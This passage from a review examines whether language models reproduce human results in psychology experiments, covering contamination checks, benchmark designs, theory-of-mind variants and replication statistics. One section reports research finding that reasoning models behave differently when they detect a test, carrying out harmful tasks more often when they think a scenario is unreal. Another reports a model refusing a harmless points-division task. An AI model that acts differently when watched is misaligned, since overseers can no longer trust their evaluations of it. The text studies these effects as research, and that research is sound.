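| Recognised experiment | Weakens, unless the setup gives it away | Survives if the name or structure gives it away |
| Hint in the wording | Disappears if the name was the hint | Survives if the hint is still there |
| Standing tendency | Survives | Survives |

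### Has the model seen the study?

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for contamination indirectly. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the data directly when a model is fully open. For other models, it suggests using material that is very unlikely to be in any training set, or testing whether the model has stored a particular text.

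*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) combined several such checks on a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in law and in ethics, but by only 2.1 in history. The subjects with large drops tended to have more questions available on the web.

Rewording has had much less effect in the few psychology experiments where researchers have tried it. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models two studies in their original wording, in a paraphrase, and with the names of people and places replaced by general descriptions. One was Joshua Knobe's study of a company chairman who cares only about profit. People say he harmed the environment intentionally if his plan damages it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the plan improves it. The other was the trust game, in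 which one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to send back.

The researchers' agreement score runs from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.968 on Knobe's study in its original wording and at least 0.916 on the rewritten versions. They scored 0.352 on the trust game in its original wording and at least 0.321 after rewriting.

The researchers also asked two models to name the source of each study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's study in every run and gpt-oss-120b in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced its result almost perfectly. DeepSeek recognised the trust game in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 65%, but both reproduced its result badly. So a model can recognise an experiment without behaving like its participants. There is weaker evidence that a model can match people without having seen the study, because gpt-oss-120b may have read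 many discussions of Knobe's chairman scenario without being able to name their source. The rewritten versions also kept each study's structure, quantities and answer options.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models materials from published experiments on commonsense reasoning and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. The closeness of a model's guess to the real title did not correlate significantly with how well its answers fitted the human data (r was about 0.1 for both models). However, most of these experiments are much less famous than Asch's, and a model can have learned a result without being able to give the paper's title.

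### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose presents PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that varies an experiment's name and content separately. The prompt either tells the model which experiment it is taking part in (the named condition) or presents the same task as routine work (the blind condition). Each experiment also has a textbook version and a version with invented content. The prompt varies the model's persona too: none, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly"), or a disagreeable one that is sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

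This makes twelve combinations. Bose ran each 20 times, with 8 to 12 items per run. The released data has 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which turned out not to work as tests of a model. Bose ran the conformity test on three open models, but ran the other experiments only on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results without a persona for four of the experiments, next to typical human figures.

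| | People | Blind, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

**Conformity.** Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. Gpt-oss-120B never followed them in the blind condition, but followed them in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named Asch's experiment. In its conforming answers, it stated the correct length and then said that it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. These results rule out a general tendency to conform on easy questions like these, but they don't show whether the model was acting out Asch's result or responding to the word "conformity" in the prompt.

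Without a persona, the two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. With the name and the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with invented symbols, as we would expect if it depended on the familiar lines. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which Bose takes as a sign of a more general mechanism. But without the persona, invented symbols cut its conformity by more than half, so familiar content seems to have affected gpt-oss-120B too.

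Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The anchoring index measures how far they move. If anchors of 100 and 500 lead to typical estimates of 200 and 400, the index is (400 − 200)/(500 − 100) = 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as much as the anchor did.

For facts that gpt-oss-120B knew, the index was exactly 0 in every condition. For invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, and naming the experiment made little difference. The model seems to have a standing tendency to use the anchor when it doesn't know the answer, but this may not be a bias. When a question is about a commodity that doesn't exist, the number in the question is the only information available, so using it is sensible. Unlike the model, people are still influenced by an anchor when they know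 something about the answer. To test the model for this, researchers would need questions that it can partly answer.

In the original framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but most choose the gamble when the same options are worded in terms of deaths. The framing effect is the share choosing the certain option when the options are worded as gains, minus the share choosing it when they are worded as losses. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option. When the prompt named the experiment, it chose that option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a framing effect of 0.62.

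The effect was even larger in an invented story about a logistics failure. If the model were only repeating the published answer to the disease problem, the effect should have been smaller in the new story. The model could still have learned the general pattern of framing experiments, in which people avoid risk when outcomes are described as gains and accept it when they are described as losses, and applied that pattern to the new story.

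People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, which is called the sunk cost effect. Gpt-oss-120B showed almost no sign of this in any of the twelve conditions. But the stories said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model had little reason to continue. A story in which the two options were more evenly matched would be a better test.

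When the prompt named the experiment, adding a disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models and reversed gpt-oss-120B's framing effect, but reduced anchoring only slightly. Describing the model as comfortable disagreeing is close to instructing it not to conform, so these results don't show that the model was simulating a personality.

Apart from conformity, the study's evidence for each effect comes from only one model, and each content type was generally represented by one fixed scenario. The larger framing effect on invented content, for example, could be due to the particular logistics story used.

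### When refusals change the result

The fifth experiment used Henri Tajfel's minimal groups. People divided into groups for a trivial reason, such as preferring paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, still give more money or points to members of their own group. Gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide points between groups. Without a persona, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% of blind trials to 23.8% with the Klee and Kandinsky groups, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when a coin flip had assigned members to groups with nonsense names. With either persona, the model refused at most 4.4% of the time.

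Uneven refusals make the remaining answers hard to compare. Bose measured favouritism as the points given to the model's own group minus those given to the other group, divided by the total. Suppose a quarter of runs end in refusal and the rest average 0.24. If the model would have split the points equally in the refused runs, the true average is 0.18. If it would have given everything to its own group, the average is 0.43, and if everything to the other group, −0.07. We can't tell which is right from the published index, which was 0.08 to 0.25 when the prompt named the experiment.

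Researchers can also miss refusals. Bose's program at first recorded them as unreadable answers because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

Two other experiments failed for different reasons. One tested whether a model would agree to a costly request more often after receiving a favour. The agreeable persona always agreed and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour, so the experiment measured only the effect of the persona.

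The other tested the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. Here the "others" were repeated runs of the same model, gpt-oss-120B, which agreed with one another far more than people do. The model underestimated this agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, which looks like the reverse effect, but its estimates of modest majorities might have been reasonable for a human population. A fair test would compare those estimates with human answers.

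### Noticing the test

A model trained on psychology texts may still recognise an experiment from a blind prompt. Five participants giving the same wrong answer about a line is an obvious clue, although gpt-oss-120B either did not recognise it or did not act on it.

Models, like people, can also react when they discover that someone is testing them. Bose cites two studies of this, including *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues. Reasoning models refused more requests when they seemed to detect an audit and complied more when they took a situation to be hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal. In an obedience experiment, a model that notices the test could therefore look more or less obedient than it otherwise would, depending on what kind of test it thinks it is.

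### The bag of popcorn

The best-known dispute about altered versions concerns false-belief tests, which psychologists use to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. In one test, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate. In another test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look in the basket when he comes back.

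*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used new stories of both kinds because the originals were probably in the models' training data. In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 gave the right answers with high probability. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to these stories. The first seven should have changed what the character believes, and the last changed which character the question was about. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer, which was "chocolate" for the bag and the cat's original place for the cat.

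| Change to the story | Wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 |
| A friend she believes has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
| The basket and box are transparent | 94 |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around | 97 |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97 |
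| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

GPT-3.5 seems to have learned that people in such stories are wrong, whatever the story says. Ullman argues that these failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorised the simple answers. The comparison is fair for GPT-3.5, although some failures were less clear-cut. When the question was where Mark would look for the cat, instead of where he thought it was, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of only 54%.

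Kosinski then made the tests much stricter. The final version has 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model has to answer two questions about each of the eight stories, so a model that guessed between two answers each time would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. In the popcorn task, GPT-4 correctly changed its answer when a cousin told Sam what was in the bag. GPT-3.5 had failed when the story was changed in a very similar way.

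GPT-4 still failed when the container was transparent. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues investigated why by adding one missing inference at a time to the story. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time on the basic transparent version, below the 50% expected from guessing. Saying "see-through" instead of "transparent" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container after reading the label raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. When she instead recognised what the label said, accuracy was 27%, so the longer story was not the main reason for the improvement.

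A model can thus fail an altered version for a reason other than the one the version was meant to test. GPT-4's failures are still some evidence of weak reasoning about other minds, because that reasoning includes working out that someone who looks into a transparent container knows what is in it. The sentence that helped GPT-4 most also came close to stating the answer.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al.) found that people and models both answered the standard questions almost perfectly, but both failed some of the altered ones. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that it lacks something people have, unless people have passed the same story.

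Games against an opponent who adapts avoid part of this problem, because a model can't have read the right answer to the next round. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* used the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from people's average. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice first. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and did better than people.

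However, a model can earn more points without predicting its opponent better. The extra step raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4 points, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

A model can also pass a false-belief test without memorising it or having an ability specific to reasoning about minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that some attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. They did this for false beliefs, out-of-date photographs and a task that used no natural language. The model may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs, but at least part of its success seems to come from a more general ability to detect mismatches.

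### Close variants in current models

The models in the popcorn dispute are now old, and the strongest current models rarely fail simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a list. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each.

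The mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, so random slips don't explain the drop. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had exactly one question that the model ever got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly every time. The models usually had the skill but failed because of something specific to one version of the question.

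Most of the mistakes were about pictures. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as GPT-3.5 did with the transparent bag. That is less than 1% of all answers, although only some of the questions could produce this mistake. People make it too. In an early round of testing, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. The benchmark can't show whether people are more consistent than models, because people answered only one question from each family, and the researchers kept only questions that most people had solved and at least one model had failed.

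### What new content cannot settle

New content may be harder as well as less familiar. In the conformity experiment, the Llama models got up to 10% of the invented-symbol problems wrong even with no group present, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors. This difference makes it harder to compare how much of each model's conformity remained after the change. Researchers can partly correct for the difference by measuring how often each model is wrong without the group. They also need new human data for any version that changes the logic of an experiment, because the published results no longer show what people would do.

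A model may also recognise the plot of an experiment after every name and object in it has changed. This could have happened with Aher and colleagues' new garden-path sentences and submersion scenario. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) also warn, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, that companies can keep adding new test items to a model's training once they are published, which improves its answers without changing how it reaches them.

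Bose proposes giving an experiment the wrong name, a test that nobody has yet run on PsyAgentBench. The prompt could describe Asch's line task as a study of anchoring. A model that recognises the task from its structure might still conform, while one that responds only to the label should not. A third condition could leave out the name but keep other clues to the experiment, to test whether the structure is enough to produce the expected behaviour.

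## How many published findings reappear when models replace the participants?

The ultimatum game, Milgram's obedience experiment and the Linda problem became famous partly because their results were large, surprising and easy to describe. Most published findings are more modest, so a model's success on the famous experiments is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary ones. Training data also contains much more about the famous experiments, and a researcher who picks five experiments may pick the five that work. Testing a large set of studies chosen by a stated rule gives a success rate less prone to these biases.

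Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, first ran 154 experiments from leading psychology and management journals on GPT-4. By 2025 they had extended the study to 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. All were scenario experiments, in which participants read about a situation and report how they would judge it or act. Replacing people with a model probably changes this kind of experiment the least, since the human participants were also only reading text.

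### Main effects and interactions

Cui and colleagues counted two kinds of finding separately. Suppose a company delivers a parcel late, and customers rate the company from 0 to 10. Some receive an apology and some don't, and the delay is either one day or two weeks. These average ratings are invented:

| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| One day late | 5 | 8 |
| Two weeks late | 3 | 4 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor, averaged over the other. Apologising raises the average rating from 4 to 6, so its main effect is 2 points. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the other. The apology adds 3 points after a short delay but only 1 after a long one. A model that added 2 points after either delay would reproduce the main effect exactly but miss the interaction, which may be what the study was testing.

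Interactions are also harder to detect. With n people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ/√n for the main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many participants.

The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found a wider gap between the two in published research on media effects, where simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%).

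How often findings reappear depends on both the topic and the model. In Cui and colleagues' GPT-4 data, the odds of reproducing a finding were about 75% lower if it involved race or ethnicity, and about 45% lower if it involved ethics. They suspect that training against biased or controversial answers makes the model more cautious than people on these subjects. Chen et al. (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran nine experiments on business operations and found that larger and newer models generally did better. The smallest Qwen model they tested failed on six of the nine, while the largest succeeded on seven.

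### Significant results where people showed none

A success rate of 75% is less impressive if the model's responses produce significant effects in nearly every test. When the original study had found no significant effect, responses from the three models tested by Cui and colleagues produced one 68% to 83% of the time. In the more detailed analysis of GPT-4, the rates were 71.6% for main effects and 57.1% for interactions.

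A significant result from GPT-4 is only weak evidence that the human result was significant. The main effects were significant in 76.7% of the original results and 86.5% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 produced a significant result for 71.6% of the effects that were null in people, so it must have done so for about 91% of those that were significant in people. Ignoring direction, a significant result from GPT-4 therefore raises the probability that the human result was significant from 77% to 81%. A non-significant result is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 51%.

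Models produce so many significant results partly because their answers vary so little. Suppose the mean ratings in two conditions, each with 100 participants, differ by 0.2 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) is 0.94, well below the roughly 2 needed for significance. If the standard deviation is only 0.4, the same difference gives a t of 3.54 and a p-value of about 0.0005. GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones for 97% of main effects.

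Cui and colleagues point out that some of the extra effects could be real but too weak for the original sample to detect. Only a larger human study could confirm this in any particular case. But GPT-4 also tended to exaggerate effects that people do show. Measured as correlations, its main effects averaged 0.32, against 0.24 in the original studies. The human estimate fell below GPT-4's 95% confidence interval for 52% of effects, above it for 29% and inside it for 19%. The 19% figure overstates the disagreement, because the human estimates contain sampling error that GPT-4's narrow intervals don't allow for. But sampling error alone would not put so many more human estimates below the interval than above it. On a related scale, Fisher's z, all three models produced effects two to three times as large as those in people.

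*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* reports 12 standardised effects larger than 4, the largest of which was 21.6, at the two lowest temperatures. No effect in the human studies it used for comparison exceeded 2.

A model can exaggerate the sizes of effects and still rank them roughly correctly. The economist Steve Bickley describes a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of published results can't explain it. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A researcher with ten versions of a vaccination message could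 reasonably use such a simulation to choose which to test on people, but not to estimate how many people a message would persuade.

### Agreeing on significance but not on size

Liu and colleagues built HumanStudy-Bench to give separate scores for whether an effect appears and how large it is. A language model first screens published papers and extracts their conditions, materials and statistical tests, and people check the output. A program then takes each simulated participant through the original procedure and runs the original tests on the answers. Each simulation uses as many participants as the human study did, so a researcher can't obtain significance just by generating more answers. The first 12 studies, chosen from about 100 candidates, include the trust game, the framing problem and a study of how students think their peers feel about drinking on campus.

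The Probability Alignment Score measures how well the human and simulated results agree. It is πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ), where πₕ and πₐ are the probabilities that there is an effect, given the human and simulated data respectively. The program calculates each probability from a Bayes factor, Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there isn't, using π = Λ/(1 + Λ). In the study of the false-consensus effect, the human Λ is about 100 million, so πₕ is almost exactly 1. A simulated sample with a Λ of 0.15 has a πₐ of 0.13, so the score is also 0.13. (The paper prints 0.20 for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The program averages the scores within each study and then across studies, so that a study with many tests doesn't outweigh the others.

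The Effect Consistency Score compares the sizes of a set of effects:

ECS = ρ × 2σₐσₕ / (σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's effects and the human ones, μ is the mean effect and σ is the standard deviation of the effects. The fraction equals 1 if the two sets have the same mean and spread, and falls as they diverge.

Suppose three manipulations shift people's answers by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, and a model's by 0.6, 1.5 and 2.4. The samples are large enough that π is 0.99 for every effect in both groups, so the Probability Alignment Score is 0.98. The model also ranks the effects correctly, and ρ is 1. But its mean effect is 1.5 instead of 0.5, and its effects are three times as spread out, so the Effect Consistency Score is only 0.36/(0.54 + 0.06 + 1.00) = 0.225. Significance tests alone would not reveal this difference in effect sizes.

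Simulations can also understate an effect. Students in the drinking study rated their peers 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves on the study's scale. The simulated students showed the same misperception, but the median gap was only 0.63 points.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four designs: no description of the participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, added demographic details, and an added life story. The highest Probability Alignment Score was 0.531, for Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details. The highest Effect Consistency Score was 0.265, for Claude Haiku 4.5 told to act as a participant. They estimate that an ideal rerun on people would score about 0.93 on effect size, so sampling error in the original studies can't explain much of the shortfall. The main problem was in ranking the effects. No model's effects had a correlation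 above 0.31 with the human ones, much lower than in Ashokkumar's study. One possible reason is that Liu's 12 studies range from bargaining to moral judgement, while Ashokkumar's were all survey experiments.

In a later paper, Liu and colleagues averaged the tests differently and scored only the 45 hypotheses that later human studies had supported. GPT-5 Nano now had the best score on both measures, 0.589 when given a life story and 0.292 when told to act as a participant. A score of 0.589 means that the model is expected to reach the same conclusion as people on about 59% of tests. Individual tests often scored far from this average, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1.

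Describing the participants in more detail helped only a little. Telling a model to act as a human participant raised agreement noticeably for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and lowered it for another 15. Demographic details then added 0.034 to the average score, and a life story added nothing on average. A mixture of all ten models' answers did significantly worse than the typical single model in the first paper, but at least as well as most single models in the second. Rankings on this benchmark evidently depend on the scoring, and small differences between models aren't reliable.

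### A human-like group without human-like members

An experiment's conclusions often concern differences between people as well as the overall effect. Hoq and Weninger tested whether models reproduce such differences in a study of news headlines. People rated headlines that favoured their own political side about 0.50 points more accurate than those that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and almost zero for Llama 3.2, although each prompt stated the participant's politics.

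Gemma also distorted the interaction between the credibility labels and political affiliation. The labels' main effect was about a third of the human size (a partial η² of 0.001 against 0.003), but the interaction was four times the human size (0.008 against 0.002). A researcher who relied on Gemma would conclude that the labels' effect depends mainly on political affiliation, when in people it was mostly the same across groups.

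When participants interact, small errors in individual behaviour can also accumulate. Bin Tareaf tested groups of agents from 12 open models in five settings, including a public goods game. In this game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so contributing a point earns the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. People typically start by contributing about half their points and give less as the game goes on. Of the 11 models with results for this game, eight started at about the human level but none ended at it, so results from the first round alone would have shown good agreement.

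Some of the agents' behaviour depended on details that shouldn't matter. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In another test, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 of the 100 points. A responder trying to maximise points should then refuse anything below 40. Only one model moved its threshold there, and it was the only one trained to reason before answering. Three others had no clear threshold. Bin Tareaf concludes that experiments on groups of agents can suggest hypotheses about people but can't yet support firmer claims.

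*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a group with its members. It replicates an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 points each. A defector earns 10 points from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors get nothing. Defecting never earns less than cooperating in a single round, but everyone earns more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

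The researchers first tried nine open models on a grid of 625 players and chose Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human average. Its cooperation, like that of people, fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets. In the uneven network, players had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

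| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The averages are within 10 percentage points of the human ones, but in three of the four versions Llama 4's players were much more alike than people were. They also responded differently from people to how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. The match at group level is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected Llama 4 for its average on the grid. The other eight models, with the same rules and payoffs, produced very different levels of cooperation.

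Some human participants may have played at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the simulated players with random ones. In the uneven network, this raised the correlation between the simulated and human cooperation curves from 0.62 to 0.74. The change didn't correct the remaining players' decision rules. Such a simulation could give wrong answers to the questions researchers would most want to use it for, such as what happens when the payoffs change, because those answers depend on the rules.

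### The true result or the published one?

All these comparisons use published human results as the target, and those results may be wrong. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project that found similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. If only half of a batch of findings hold up in people, a perfect simulation should reproduce only about half of them. A model that reproduced 76% would match the published results more often than new human participants do.

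We can't tell whether this applies to Cui and colleagues' rate of 73% to 81%, because they compared the models with the original results, not with new human samples. The share of findings that replicate in humans also varies a lot between projects. Cui and colleagues cite one project with a success rate of 36% to 47% and another with 85%. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only hypotheses with later human support. This makes their human results more trustworthy, but it leaves few false findings to show whether a model repeats published mistakes.

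Repeating a simulation doesn't show whether its results match people's either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers ran in three weekly waves, on people and on samples simulated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results well but match people's less well.

A better test uses findings that researchers have already rerun on people, including some that did not replicate. Many Labs 2, in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 psychology studies, provides such a set. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) tried some of these studies on GPT-3.5, but for some of them the model gave the same answer every time, which made it impossible to calculate an effect size.

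Wong and Maier piloted several newer approaches to the same project in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*. They compared the models' results with the human reruns, counting a match if the two agreed on significance and direction. When the prompts described varied participants, including their personalities, the models matched 5 of the 9 findings that had held up in people (55.6%) and 1 of the 7 that had failed (14.3%). Without such descriptions, the figures were 16.7% and 0%.

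A model that tracked the true result would match the human reruns whether or not the original finding had held up, while one that tracked the published result would match them only where it had. The pilot looks more like the second pattern, but a model that produced significant effects almost everywhere would show the same pattern, even if it had learned nothing about the published results. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check whether the effects that appeared in the models but not in the human reruns point in the direction that the original papers reported. The models also missed 4 of the 9 findings that did hold up, so they weren't tracking either result very well.

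*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* seems to show the opposite. It used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, nine that had replicated and five that had not, and found that most of its models rarely reproduced a finding that had not replicated. Leaving out studies with unusable answers, the reported rates at temperature 1 imply that Mistral 7B reproduced 5 of 7 findings that had replicated and 1 of 4 that had not. GPT-4o did much worse at the same temperature, reproducing 2 of 6 that had replicated and 3 of 4 that had not.

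The scoring favours models that show few effects. If a model gave the same answer in every run, the researchers counted this as a failure to reproduce the finding, so a model with no variation would get credit for correctly failing to reproduce every false finding. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's reproduced findings that had held up in people with the share of findings that had held up in people that the model reproduced. Mistral scored 0.77, while predicting that every finding in the same 11 studies would hold up scores 0.78.

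## What does a match with human behaviour show about how a model reasons?

A model could reproduce every sound finding in psychology and still arrive at its answers differently from people. To conclude that it reasons as they do, researchers need an argument like this:

1. People show a pattern of behaviour, E, on some task.
2. In people, a mental process, M, produces E.
3. The model also shows E.
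4. Therefore the model uses M.

A model can give the same answer as people without reasoning as they do, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose people say that the ball costs 10 cents because they answer quickly and don't check. GPT-3 gave the same answer, but it might have remembered it from its training data. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring the same process from the same behaviour. Similarly, a theory of how birds fly doesn't explain how an aeroplane flies, because aeroplanes use different mechanisms.

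The premises can also be wrong. The published finding may not hold up in people, or the model may match people's average and little else. The accepted explanation of the human behaviour may also be wrong, which is easy to overlook. Psychologists often disagree about what people are doing. Choosing A and 4 in the card task looked like confirmation bias until results from versions with "not" in the rule favoured matching bias. The same model choosing A and 4 would have seemed to show confirmation bias before those results and matching bias after them.

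Studdiford and Lupyan raise a similar doubt about the claim that language models only match patterns while people reason with abstract models of the world. People who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes call 798 odd, which is hard to explain if they simply apply the rule.

### When a model differs from people

Some critics argue the reverse, that a model which behaves unlike people isn't reasoning, but this treats human-like answers as if they were correct. The table gives an example of each combination. The stove and wagon questions come from Studdiford and Lupyan. The card-sorting result comes from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025), which tested Centaur, the version of Llama trained on human choices.

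| | Like people | Unlike people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Soup is on a stove, and Ali turns on the stove. People and models say that the soup gets warmer. | On puzzles like the bat and ball, GPT-4 is nearly always right, while most people's answers are wrong. |
| Incorrect | Ali is in a wagon and pushes on it. People and models usually say that the wagon moves. | The rule for sorting a set of cards changes. Centaur keeps using the old rule much more often than people do. |

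The soup example is the weakest evidence of how a model reasons, because any process that works would give that answer. The shared mistake about the wagon is more informative, since a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-4's success on the puzzles is a counterexample to the critics' argument, because solving a puzzle that most people get wrong doesn't suggest a lack of reasoning.

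As developers train a model, its answers can even become more correct but less human-like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models from three families with versions that had received further training. They measured how well each model predicted nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and models trained to reason did worse by 0.14. The differences were small, but they appeared in almost every comparison and were largest on reasoning and language tasks.

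The researchers suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If we judged reasoning by its resemblance to people's, a model would seem to reason worse after this training, even though it solved more problems.

Mistakes that people don't make, such as Centaur's on the sorting task, are a better reason to doubt a model's ability, but they still need careful interpretation. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière describe two ways of underestimating models. One is to overlook something incidental that stops a model from showing an ability it has. For example, GPT-4's answers about the transparent container improved greatly when the story stated that the character recognised what was inside. The other is to dismiss a method as not genuine because people don't use it. A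 model that solved a logic puzzle by checking every case would be using a good method, even though few people would solve it that way.

### How much a match should count

A match supports M to the extent that M predicts it better than the alternatives do. Suppose for now that a model either uses M or recalls published results. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of M after the test = odds of M before × P(E | M) / P(E | recall).

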